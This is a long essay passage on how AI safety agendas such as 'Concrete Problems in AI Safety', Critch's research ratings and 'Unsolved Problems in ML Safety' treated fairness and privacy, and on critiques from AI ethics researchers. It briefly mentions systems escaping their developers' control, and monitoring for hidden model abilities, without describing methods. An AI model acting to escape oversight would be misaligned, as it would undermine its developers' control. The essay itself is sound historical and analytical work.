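They also saw a danger in the fallback. If the system ignores whatever leaks out of the meeting room, the committee may come to believe that there are no leaks. Someone who later disabled the feature would find a large store of private information ready for the system to use.

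This is a case of the "fruitful intersection" that Amodei and colleagues had hoped for, but only safety research gains from it. The mathematics supplied by fairness and privacy researchers protects the overseers of a future system, with no direct benefit to defendants or patients.

### Governance demands

Five months later, Critch (2020) made a stronger case for fairness research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He published the post in November on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for people who work on the risks of advanced AI. In it, he rated ten established research areas by how much they might help with existential safety. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said that he had deferred to essentially nobody in choosing them.

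Critch also proposed that "AI safety" keep its everyday meaning and cover any risk from an AI system, including a self-driving car crash, while "existential safety" would mean preventing extinction or something comparably bad. He thought that people who said "AI safety" but secretly meant extinction would not be able to keep this up as the field grew. His scores therefore measure how much a field helps prevent the worst outcomes, and a high score for fairness does not imply that an unfair system is unsafe.

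Critch's argument depends on what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI technology to have, or avoid, some effect on society as a whole. His examples were that AI should be fair, should not degrade civic integrity, and should not lead to human extinction. Legislators seldom pass a requirement that looks technically impossible, so a company that would rather not comply can say that nobody knows how. This is hard to dispute if a solution is ten years of research away, but the excuse is much weaker if the solution is one year away or already published. Once one company meets the demand, it has shown that the others could.

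Critch thought the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety was to work on solutions before there was demand for them, provided that nobody exaggerated how complete the solutions were. Fairness was his example of a demand that already existed. Researchers who show that companies can meet this demand also strengthen the case for governing AI at all, which he considered very important.

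The argument is hard to apply to fairness because fairness criteria conflict. Critch's list of valuable papers includes the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues that shows this conflict, as an example of attention to social values that are hard to put into code, but a company could cite the same theorem as an excuse. Researchers can show how to equalize error rates or calibrate scores within each group, but someone else has to decide which of these the public is demanding.

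Critch also valued fairness research because it makes researchers think about values that serve a whole society and about the people around their inventions, which he believed gives them a greater sense of responsibility. It also draws attention to unfair uses of power. He argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, and he hoped that concern for fairness would discourage the premature release of systems that concentrate power in a few hands. He cited no evidence that fairness researchers are more cautious than their colleagues, and he acknowledged that most of them did not have existential safety in mind.

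### Critch's scores for ten research areas

The table gives seven of the ten areas, with scores out of ten. Neglect measures how far technical progress fell short of what Critch thought necessary.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Place in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | No heading of its own |
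| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | Related problem, as transparency |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | No heading of its own |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | Related problem |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | Core problem |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | Close to scalable oversight |
| Robustness to distributional shift | 1 | 5 | 3 | Core problem |

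Critch thus ranked two of the 2016 paper's core problems below fairness, which that paper had set aside. He gave robustness the lowest score because companies need reliable products and will pay for the research anyway. He thought further progress would mostly let them release more AI sooner. He also complained that researchers in the area seldom think about how society is structured, and so cannot see the consequences of the technology they help to build. Preference learning, which includes the method based on pairs of video clips that Amodei had described in 2017, got the same score for much the same reasons.

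Side effects fared somewhat better. Critch distinguished between bungling a task for a system's own users and harming other people. He thought the second was more important and harder to detect, especially when several systems interact to cause the harm and no one is clearly responsible. Yet most research was about bungled tasks. On this account, the field had followed the vase experiment in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rather than the paper's stated aim of preventing harm to other people.

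Accountability scored 8 because Critch wanted the public to be able to hold technology companies responsible for what they build. He compared them with drug companies, which must be certified, follow standard safety procedures, and allow outside audits if they want to develop synthetic viruses. In 2020, a technology company could build an equally dangerous algorithm in a private laboratory under virtually no public rules.

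Privacy has no row in Critch's table. He came closest to the subject when he praised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, for establishing that governments would regulate companies' use of data, which later laws could improve on. He did not expect it to be enough, because the game-playing program AlphaZero had reached superhuman skill through computing alone, without data from people. A law about data would therefore not restrain a company that had enough computers.

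### Objections from Christiano and other readers

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", commented several times on Critch's post. He disputed Critch's low opinion of robustness and of alignment, which Critch defined as getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Christiano did not object to the fairness score.

In discussing robustness, Christiano and Critch disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If researchers raise reliability from 5 to 7, the company can release the product with a speed of 3 instead of 5, so the public gets a slower but more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much that it can be treated as the only factor. On his view, the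 company would wait until reliability reached 7 anyway, so the research only makes the release earlier.

Both of them wrote as though a product were equally reliable for all its users. A speech recogniser might get 95% of words right for nine-tenths of its users and 70% for the remaining tenth, who have a different accent. Its average is 92.5%, so a company that wants 92% will release it. Research that improved accuracy on the rarer accent would make the product fairer but would not bring the release forward, because the product already met the company's target. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated failures on unfamiliar accents as distributional shift. Critch's main reason for the low score does not apply to problems of this kind.

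Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by considering governance demands. These are usually vague, and he gave fairness as an example. Engineers have to work out which behaviour satisfies the demand, find a way to reward it in training, and then make sure the system maintains it in every situation. The last step is robustness to distributional shift, so fairness, which Critch scored 6, depends on work in a field he scored 1. A reader posting as William_S added that people's views about fairness probably have no simple formula, so a system will have to learn them through preference learning. He conceded that commercial incentives might produce the necessary progress anyway. This is the best defence of Critch's scores, since an indispensable field may not need more researchers.

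Christiano argued that very capable systems might pursue goals nobody wants, and that alignment makes this less likely by letting developers control what their systems try to do. Critch had written that using aligned systems to make the world safer comes close to taking it over. Christiano also opposed taking over the world, but he pointed out that aligned systems might just help people negotiate agreements. He expected firms and governments to use any alignment technique that works for one person, and AI systems to take part in markets and democracies on people's behalf. Institutions would still need improving, but he did not think computer scientists were the best people to do it. A reader called Nisan turned Critch's argument around, suggesting that better alignment techniques would also support a demand that companies not sell products that do things literally no one wants.

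Critch answered that giving everybody a more powerful assistant might only hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted systems that fit into society, which for him meant that outsiders could see they were beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he believed, people would fight over what a system was doing and whether it was fair, and such conflict would make extinction more likely. He estimated that the largest share of existential risk came from problems other than a system failing to serve its users or creators.

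Christiano suspected that most of the post's unusual opinions came from unusual estimates of this sort, and he was probably right. Fairness research deserves its score if conflict among people and institutions is likely to lead to catastrophe. Someone who instead expects catastrophe to come from a system that escapes its developers' control has little reason to rank fairness above robustness.

Daniel Filan, a fellow safety researcher, questioned whether governance demands deserve so much respect. He wrote that some are unjust or useless, as when established firms capture a regulator and get rules that hold back their competitors. He was similarly wary of the praise for GDPR, because the value of a precedent for regulating data depends on the regulations that follow. Critch agreed that researchers should work on the legitimate demands, and defended fairness as a useful one: "When things are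 more fair, people fight less, which is better/safer." He was not much bothered that researchers had yet to agree on the best kind of fairness, as long as they were thinking about it. COMPAS is a difficult case for this view, because Northpointe and ProPublica were fighting about which kind of fairness to apply.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that regulators were waiting for new techniques. Makers of such equipment already have to document every step of development and submit to audits, and a regulator can keep their products off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on other powerful AI systems without advances in fairness research. This is a good objection where the demand is for oversight in general. An auditor checking whether a system is fair does need a way to measure fairness, but researchers had already produced many such measures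 by 2020.

### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct successor to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped to write both. It revises and expands the earlier collection of problems with five years of hindsight. It defines machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are risks of rare events that may have enormous effects. Fairness and privacy would fit easily into research that makes adoption more beneficial, but they are not what the definition emphasizes.

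Hendrycks and colleagues divided machine learning safety into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand rare events and attackers. Monitoring means detecting malicious use, strange inputs and abilities that nobody knew a model had. Alignment researchers try to build models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks or rash decisions by political leaders.

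*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) covers security and abuse, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had left out. It includes defence against attackers under robustness and the detection of malicious users under monitoring. Attacks are deliberate, so a focus on accidents could no longer justify leaving out fairness, but the paper still covers neither fairness nor privacy.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scope statement is nonetheless very like the earlier one. Their section on related agendas mentions the many researchers who study how machine learning affects society, including those working on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics. "We strongly support research on these related areas," they wrote, but "for purposes of scope" they turned to papers about creating safe machine learning systems. Taken literally, this only limits which papers the section reviews, but it implies that papers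 on fairness and privacy are not about making systems safe. Neither subject has a heading among the research problems in the rest of the agenda.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical researchers, which might be a reason to say little about policy but does not explain why they said little about privacy. The two privacy papers they cited, by Abadi and colleagues on training with differential privacy and by Shokri and colleagues on membership inference, are both technical.

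Fairness appears under alignment, as a value for models to learn. Researchers in value learning look for better approximations of what people care about, so that companies and policymakers can give systems better goals. Hendrycks and colleagues listed fairness, wellbeing, and people getting what they deserve among the important values, and they wanted models used in legal settings to understand justice.

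Chouldechova's criteria, by contrast, test a program's decisions and do not require it to understand anything. A model might predict very well what people will call fair and still make more mistakes about one group than another. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised the general difficulty, observing that sociopaths know what is moral without being moved by it, and they treated putting values into practice as a separate research problem. The dispute over COMPAS would also carry over to value learning, because people who disagree about fairness will teach a model different things. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a model that can detect when a moral question is contentious, but someone would still have to settle the dispute.

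Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned privacy as an example in a passage about corporate incentives. They wrote that the pursuit of profit has led some companies to destroy rainforests, lie about cigarettes, invade users' privacy and cut corners on safety. They concluded that a company may give a powerful system goals that are not in the public interest. They proposed no research to prevent invasions of privacy.

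Differential privacy appears among the references on defence against attackers. It limits how much one record can change a program's output, and the same approach can limit how much a few altered pixels change how the program classifies an image. As in ARCHES, safety researchers found the technique useful for something other than protecting the privacy of people in the data.

The proposals on monitoring come close to addressing fairness. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted calibrated models, but the directions they proposed do not include checking calibration within each group, which fairness researchers ask for. Suppose a model gives everyone in two groups of 100 people a 70% chance of repaying a loan, and 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second repay. The model is perfectly calibrated over all 200 people, since 140 repay, but it underrates the first group and overrates the second.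 Anyone who already has the data and knows who belongs to which group could add the check with little extra work.

### The importance scale

An appendix may contain a fuller reason for the omission, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not present it as one. They rated each research problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress researchers can expect to make). For importance, a problem gets one dot if progress on it reduces the risk of catastrophes, two if it directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three if it directly reduces the risk of the more plausible potential permanent catastrophes.

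The scale has no level for lesser harms. A new method that kept thousands of defendants from being wrongly flagged would not earn one dot unless someone could show that it also made a catastrophe less likely. Elsewhere in the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues considered smaller problems, such as the near-term risk that an individual system is unreliable, which would include a speech recogniser that fails on an accent. But when they advised researchers on which problems to choose, they measured importance only by catastrophes.

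The popularity of fairness research is a less convincing explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the lowest neglectedness score to any problem among the ten most studied topics at leading conferences, and Critch had already noted a lot of excitement about fairness. But defence against attackers also received the lowest score and stayed in the agenda.

The importance scale also explains why fairness is treated in two different ways. Value learning gets three dots because a future system that learns human values incorrectly might do huge, permanent damage. Making a present-day classifier fair helps the people it classifies, but the scale does not count that benefit.

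Critch's argument challenges that conclusion. If meeting the demand for fairness makes AI easier to govern, fairness research indirectly reduces the risk of catastrophe and should get at least one dot. Hendrycks and colleagues argued similarly about safety that regulators can set higher and more practical standards once researchers have solutions ready, but they did not extend this reasoning to fairness. They also cited ARCHES for its discussion of safety with several stakeholders.

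The table compares these documents with the paper of 2016.

| Document | Year | Treatment of fairness | Treatment of privacy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | 2016 | Set aside as a related problem | Set aside as a related problem | Accidents are "another class of problem" |
| ARCHES | 2020 | A "non-safety" issue that could become existential; a source of methods | A need of the people who oversee AI; differential privacy as a possible tool | Focus on human extinction |
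| Critch's post | 2020 | 6 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety | No score, but praise for GDPR | Fairness research meets a governance demand; none for leaving out privacy |
| "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" | 2021 | Left out as a field; included as a value for models to learn | Left out as a field; mentioned as an example of company misconduct | "For purposes of scope" |

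## What AI ethics researchers said about being left out

Safety researchers decided what went into these agendas, and researchers who studied fairness, privacy and the social effects of AI objected for different reasons. Some thought that harms already happening were getting too little attention. Others thought "accident" was a poor description of how AI systems fail once people use them. Another complaint was that the people who drew up the list of dangers had picked the ones that threatened people like themselves.

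### Present harms and future ones

On 26 June 2016, five days after OpenAI announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Kate Crawford argued in the New York Times that fear of superintelligence was distracting people from the discrimination already built into programs used in policing, advertising and the courts. COMPAS was one of her examples. In a tweet about the article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", Crawford said it would explain "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator".

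That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, developed the argument in the journal Nature, in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). Both had helped to organise the White House workshops. They accepted that AI would not necessarily make worse decisions than people do. But they complained that hospitals and courts were already using such systems, while researchers had no agreed way to measure the effects on a population over time.

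Crawford and Calo found the existing responses useful but insufficient. Companies followed the rules and fixed problems as they arose, as Google did when it changed its photo software after the software labelled Black people as gorillas. Designers asked future users about their values, but usually assumed that somebody would build the system. Public debate focused on thought experiments, such as a machine that takes over the world or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo pointed out that the driverless car example does not help anyone decide whether to spend the money on public transport instead.

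Crawford and Calo proposed social-systems analysis, which follows a system's effects on everyone involved, from the first idea to regulation. One of their examples was a computer-generated "heat map" of the people in Chicago most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the map made certain people more likely to be targeted by the police but did not reduce crime. They wanted analysts to consult residents, examine the history of the police data, and ask whether the police used similar techniques to identify officers likely to commit misconduct.

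Neither article responds to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In the New York Times, Crawford criticized public warnings like those of Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. The Nature comment's ten references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a technical paper on a "red button" for stopping a system that is getting out of control, but not "Concrete Problems". Olah had made a similar complaint four days before Crawford's article, calling most earlier discussion of AI safety hypothetical. He wanted machine learning research instead, whereas Crawford and Calo wanted law, sociology and anthropology as well.

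Crawford and Calo's proposal exposes a gap in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which took the designer's task as given. They also wanted someone to ask whether the system should be built at all, and whether a prototype was ready for a hospital or a courtroom.

People on the safety side had the opposite impression of who was being ignored. Conn, who watched all four White House symposia that summer, noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. She worked for an organisation concerned with long-term risk, while Crawford and Calo were concerned with present harms, so each side may have noticed when its own concerns were left out. Neither side supported its impression with counts. Both could also be right, because Crawford and Calo were describing public debate and Conn was describing what speakers said at a few meetings.

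The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. It cited research including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the citation.

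On 31 March 2023, AI ethics researchers replied through DAIR, a research institute, to the open letter calling for a pause on AI development. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) quotes the statement at length. The researchers listed harms including worker exploitation and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but thought that fearmongering and hype about powerful digital minds overshadowed those proposals.

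Few of these concerns match the subjects that Amodei and colleagues had set aside under fairness and privacy. Data theft is close to privacy, but differential privacy does not stop a company from taking people's work without asking. Equal error rates would not help an underpaid worker. Adding the two missing subjects to a safety agenda would have addressed only a small part of the criticism.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied in the same article that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and Dan Hendrycks, who had led "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", defended paying attention to events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

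"Ignoring" is too strong, since the letter also warned that AI could flood the internet with propaganda. Mitchell's criticism of the letter's priorities was better supported, because a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left every existing system in use, including the ones she was worried about.

People can argue that present harms deserve more attention without denying future ones. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI could make existential threats worse without reaching human-level intelligence. She had argued in her research that present systems could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in Scientific American that August, writing that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and that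 the danger to humanity was imagined.

This stronger version depends on a forecast of how likely uncontrollable AI is. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which tries to calm the quarrel, identifies this question as probably the main difference between the two groups. People in AI ethics tend to think the likelihood is negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers tend to expect that developers will eventually be able to build such systems, and some of them compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also complain that critics often answer them with insults instead of arguments. Evidence of discrimination today shows that the discrimination needs attention, but it can't settle how likely uncontrollable AI is.

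### Whether "accident" describes real failures

Crawford and Calo also describe a program that researchers trained to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it advised sending patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so few appeared in the records as having needed further care.

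For example, suppose pneumonia would kill 20% of asthma patients if they were sent home, but kills 5% of those in intensive care and 10% of all other patients. Because every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for people with asthma and 10% for everyone else. A program trained on these records will rate asthma patients as lower risk. If doctors rely on that rating and send them home, their death rate will rise from 5% to 20%.

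This fits the 2016 definition of an accident, since the harm is unintended and comes from poor design. It also resembles distributional shift, because the link between asthma and survival changes once the program replaces the hospital's rule. But reweighting the data would not help, because it works only if the link stays the same. Someone has to learn about the rule, probably by asking a doctor.

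Raji and Dobbe (2023) made this kind of argument directly against the safety agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. Deborah Raji was known for her audits of commercial face recognition, and Roel Dobbe works on the safety of public systems. They were responding to the 2016 paper itself, which Crawford had not done in either of her articles. Their paper appeared online in January 2024, but they had written it for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, apparently in 2020. If so, it predates the pause letter by about three years.

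Raji and Dobbe describe AI safety as the prevention of accidents that arise when a system departs unexpectedly from what its designer intended. Amodei and colleagues' definition is broader, since "poor design" might include a badly designed test programme or hospital procedure. But nearly all the remedies in their 2016 paper concern the learning system, so the narrower reading fairly reflects how the paper applies the definition. Raji and Dobbe took three of the paper's five problems and compared each with real cases.

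The cases for safe exploration were crashes involving Uber and Tesla. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one, and the woman in charge of this car was watching a video on her phone.

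When Uber's car hit Herzberg, its software was not trying new actions in order to learn, so this was not exploration in the 2016 paper's sense. But Uber was experimenting by testing an unfinished product on a public road among people who had not agreed to take part. Crawford and four co-authors had written about the ethics of such "autonomous experimentation" in 2016. A better learning algorithm might have recognised Herzberg, but Uber would still have had to decide how many people to put in the car.

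Tesla went further by making its customers the supervisors. In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a car on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, failed to brake for a truck crossing its path. Investigators criticised a design that let drivers stop paying attention and use the system on roads it was not meant for. Amodei and colleagues had suggested human supervision as one way to make exploration safer. The crashes show that a supervisor may be inattentive for reasons the company could have foreseen.

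The example of a side effect was a lawsuit about privacy. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how customers would rate films, and released more than 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers with their names removed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas showed that removing the names did not make the data anonymous. For 99% of the records, an attacker could identify a subscriber's record from eight ratings and their dates, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Subscribers sued in 2009, including a mother who had not told people she was a lesbian and feared that her ratings would reveal it. Netflix settled the following year and cancelled a second contest.

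The loss of privacy in the Netflix contest was a side effect, as the 2016 paper used the term, because the contest rewarded only accurate predictions. Raji and Dobbe thus treated privacy as a core safety problem, while Amodei and colleagues had listed it as a related subject. But the 2016 paper's penalties for side effects would not have worked here, because Netflix, not a program, caused the harm by publishing the data before any contestant had trained a model.

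Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments to cancer doctors. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one test case, the patient was bleeding severely and the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Specialists at one New York hospital had trained the program largely on invented patients rather than real records. The hospital said no real patient had received the advice.

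Watson had the oversight problem that Amodei and colleagues had described, because specialists' time is expensive and IBM used a little of it in place of a lot. The remedies in their 2016 paper would help a program to generalise from a few expert judgements, but would not settle whose judgements to use. Some doctors in other countries complained that Watson's advice suited American patients. Watson also only made recommendations, and Amodei and colleagues thought that systems of this kind had limited potential to cause harm.

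Raji and Dobbe concluded that the existing vocabulary covers a range of the problems that arise in use. They thought it needed a wider "sociotechnical" framing, which treats a system as the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. This is more moderate than saying the safety agenda was wrong, and the cases support it. In each, the 2016 term describes a real problem, and the most useful remedy lies outside the program.

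A handful of cases can show that some failures have causes outside the software, but not how common such failures are. Raji and Dobbe chose well-known failures that journalists, courts or investigators had already examined, and these groups tend to ask what managers did. A random sample of four would not have shown how common they are either. Even if all four failures had causes outside the software, the true share of such failures could be as low as 47%, since at that rate four out of four would turn up about 5% of the time. Raji and Dobbe also left reward hacking and distributional shift untested, the two problems where a purely technical account might work best.

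Safety researchers would most likely reply that the work can be divided. Olah wrote that it was essential to ground concerns about AI in machine learning research and to develop practical engineering methods. A machine learning researcher can improve a pedestrian detector while somebody else writes the rules for test drivers. This is reasonable as long as somebody does write them. Uber's car had a technical fault, and there was also a fault in the staffing that was supposed to guard against it.

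Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, saw the division of labour itself as the problem. They compared three research fields by the danger each tried to prevent: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and accidents for research on robots that work around people. They judged that safety researchers' study of society remained "limited to catastrophic risk evaluation", in cases where humanity's survival was at stake. One co-author, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a leading safety group, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

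The ethics researchers' description suits Bostrom better than it suits Amodei and colleagues, who wrote about accidents and chose not to base their argument on extinction. The more useful part of the ethics researchers' paper is a set of traps borrowed from the sociology of technology. Researchers fall into the "framing trap" when they define the system they are studying too narrowly and leave out a part that matters. In the "ripple effect trap", they overlook how a technology changes the society that adopts it. Research on driverless cars, for instance, tends to model their effects on traffic without asking whether such cars should become the main form of transport.

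Andrus and colleagues also criticized fairness researchers, saying they may treat decisions about loans and jail as the same mathematical problem. They recommended training graduate students in clinics, as medical and law schools do, where the students would work with the people a system will affect. They offered no evidence that this training produces safer systems.

### Who chose the problems

Crawford also observed in her 2016 article that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence were rich white men, and suggested that they feared a machine predator because little else threatened them. She argued that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate reasons to worry about AI.

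Others repeated the point over the following years. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* quotes Bender, who wrote in 2023 that elites were "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". The "Stochastic Parrots" statement rejected adjusting to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals". Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* reports on an open letter that Gebru also signed. Its signatories blamed technology executives and their publicists for defining the risks of technology in the media, while the harms fell disproportionately on the signatories' own communities.

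This is plausible as an explanation of what people notice. Most pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are far less accurate on darker skin, yet earlier studies had judged the error acceptable. The American drug regulator did not issue a formal alert until 2021. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Black engineers did much of the work that exposed this, although they make up 5% of engineers in the United States. But they did not know who had designed the face recognition and photo software that failed on darker faces, and they wrote that the link between diversity and safety needs more study.

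The argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss a danger. Wealthy men may notice superintelligence because it threatens them too, but that doesn't affect how likely it is. If it did cause a catastrophe, the people Crawford was defending would also suffer. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* adds that people of many backgrounds, on the political left and right, take uncontrollable AI seriously. It also describes the safety side's resentment of critics who trace all its concerns to racism or eugenics, and who use one acronym for several distinct movements.

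The same paper considers whether the word "safety" favours one side. If researchers use it only for the risk of extinction, they imply that discrimination does not threaten the safety of the people it affects. "Ethics" is misleading too, since some of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI are concerned with the far future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who published a later version, described AI ethics and AI safety as two overlapping communities.

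Bender objected even to calling the situation a split. In her July 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", she argued that the word "schism" implies a single field that broke in two, and that no such field had existed. In her account, research on the harms of automated systems had its own history and scholars, and people worried about rogue machines had not helped to build it or broken away from it.

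The histories mostly support her. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), Dean, Gilbert and colleagues wrote that AI safety and fair machine learning "lack a common origin". They traced fairness research to data mining and older work on bias in computer systems, and safety to fears that AI research would produce something its makers couldn't control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does use the word "schism", based on a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers in which researchers clustered strongly within their own field and few links joined the two groups. That is good evidence of a gap in recent research, but it does not show that the two fields were ever united.

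Although the two fields had separate origins, they did have contact. Amodei and colleagues cited six works on fairness in 2016. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, described a workshop she had helped organise, largely to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. The programme listed fairness, alongside reward hacking and side effects, as part of the problem of specifying what a system is for. Bender was right about where the fields came from, but by 2019 some safety researchers were treating fairness as one of their own problems, which AI ethics researchers also objected to.

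### Lessons from older disasters

By 2026 critics were relying less on who had chosen the problems and more on the study of industrial accidents. The title of *Unsafe at any AUC* echoes Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on individual drivers. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. If s⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen person who will have some outcome and s⁻ the score of one who will not, then, ignoring ties,

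AUC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻).

A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing.

Kroll and colleagues argue that a good score on such a measure does not make a system safe. One of their examples is a program that selected patients for extra medical care, using their past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on healthcare than white patients with the same condition. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $3,000 a year and the other $5,000 because the first has worse access to doctors. A model that predicts costs perfectly has an AUC of 1 for identifying expensive patients, but it will always rank the second patient ahead of the first for extra care.

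Amodei and colleagues would have called this a wrong objective function. Kroll and colleagues were more interested in why the developers, who were explicitly worried about bias, failed to see it. They looked for answers in the study of earlier disasters and drew six lessons they think AI developers have yet to learn.

| Lesson | Earlier failure | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger space shuttle | Treating a benchmark score as proof of safety |
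| Incentives work against caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot stop a release |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Talk of an "AI race" |
| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelined research on harms |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe whole | Chernobyl | Relying on filters added to a model |
| Operators take the blame | Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" who becomes liable |

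In the Boeing case, such causes combined with technical ones. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The subsystem behaved differently in the 737 MAX, pilots were not told about key differences, and two of the aircraft crashed. An AI researcher would see the change from tanker to airliner as something like distributional shift. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to business pressure, which led Boeing to suppress many of its safety activities.

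Kroll and colleagues also return to the Uber crash. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had failed too. Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. People who only monitor a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what is going on. The same could happen to a nurse who must catch a medical chatbot's mistakes, or to a judge reading risk scores.

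Kroll and colleagues mostly favour remedies that concern authority. They would give critics inside a company protection and a real say in decisions, and before a launch they would have teams imagine that the project has failed and explain why. Their best working example comes from the technology industry, where engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. A service with a promised availability of 99.9% may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the engineers can delay new features, and a manager who overrules them has to account for it.

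An error budget works because managers have agreed to it in advance, usually at a company that loses money when its website is down, but a company may lose nothing when its software wrongly rejects a rental applicant. Kroll and colleagues recognise this difficulty and expect that regulators or others outside the firm will have to apply pressure where safety conflicts with its interests.

They extend this criticism to much of the work of AI ethics researchers. They argue that bias benchmarks, audits and documentation, like alignment training and safety filters, address a component and do not establish that the whole system is safe. They do not want to abandon any of these measures, but a company can pass a fairness test and still release a harmful product, or fail the test and release it anyway.

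*Unsafe at any AUC* is weakest in its treatment of more capable AI. Kroll and colleagues "reject questions of risk 'from AI'" and from hypothetical future inventions because they hold that harm comes from how the parts of a real system interact. This argument supports studying such risks in context, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. Haste, suppressed warnings and weak reviewers could all contribute to an AI system escaping its developers' control, and the lessons in the paper's table would apply to that failure as much as to a biased hospital program.

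Some safety researchers have taken up part of the criticism. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field's focus on technology pushed complex social effects aside, then widened to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. Kroll and colleagues, writing a month earlier, thought most safety research still aimed at better components. They called their argument one about jurisdiction because they did not think technical developers should decide what counts as safe.

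## Fairness and privacy folded into safety, and the objections

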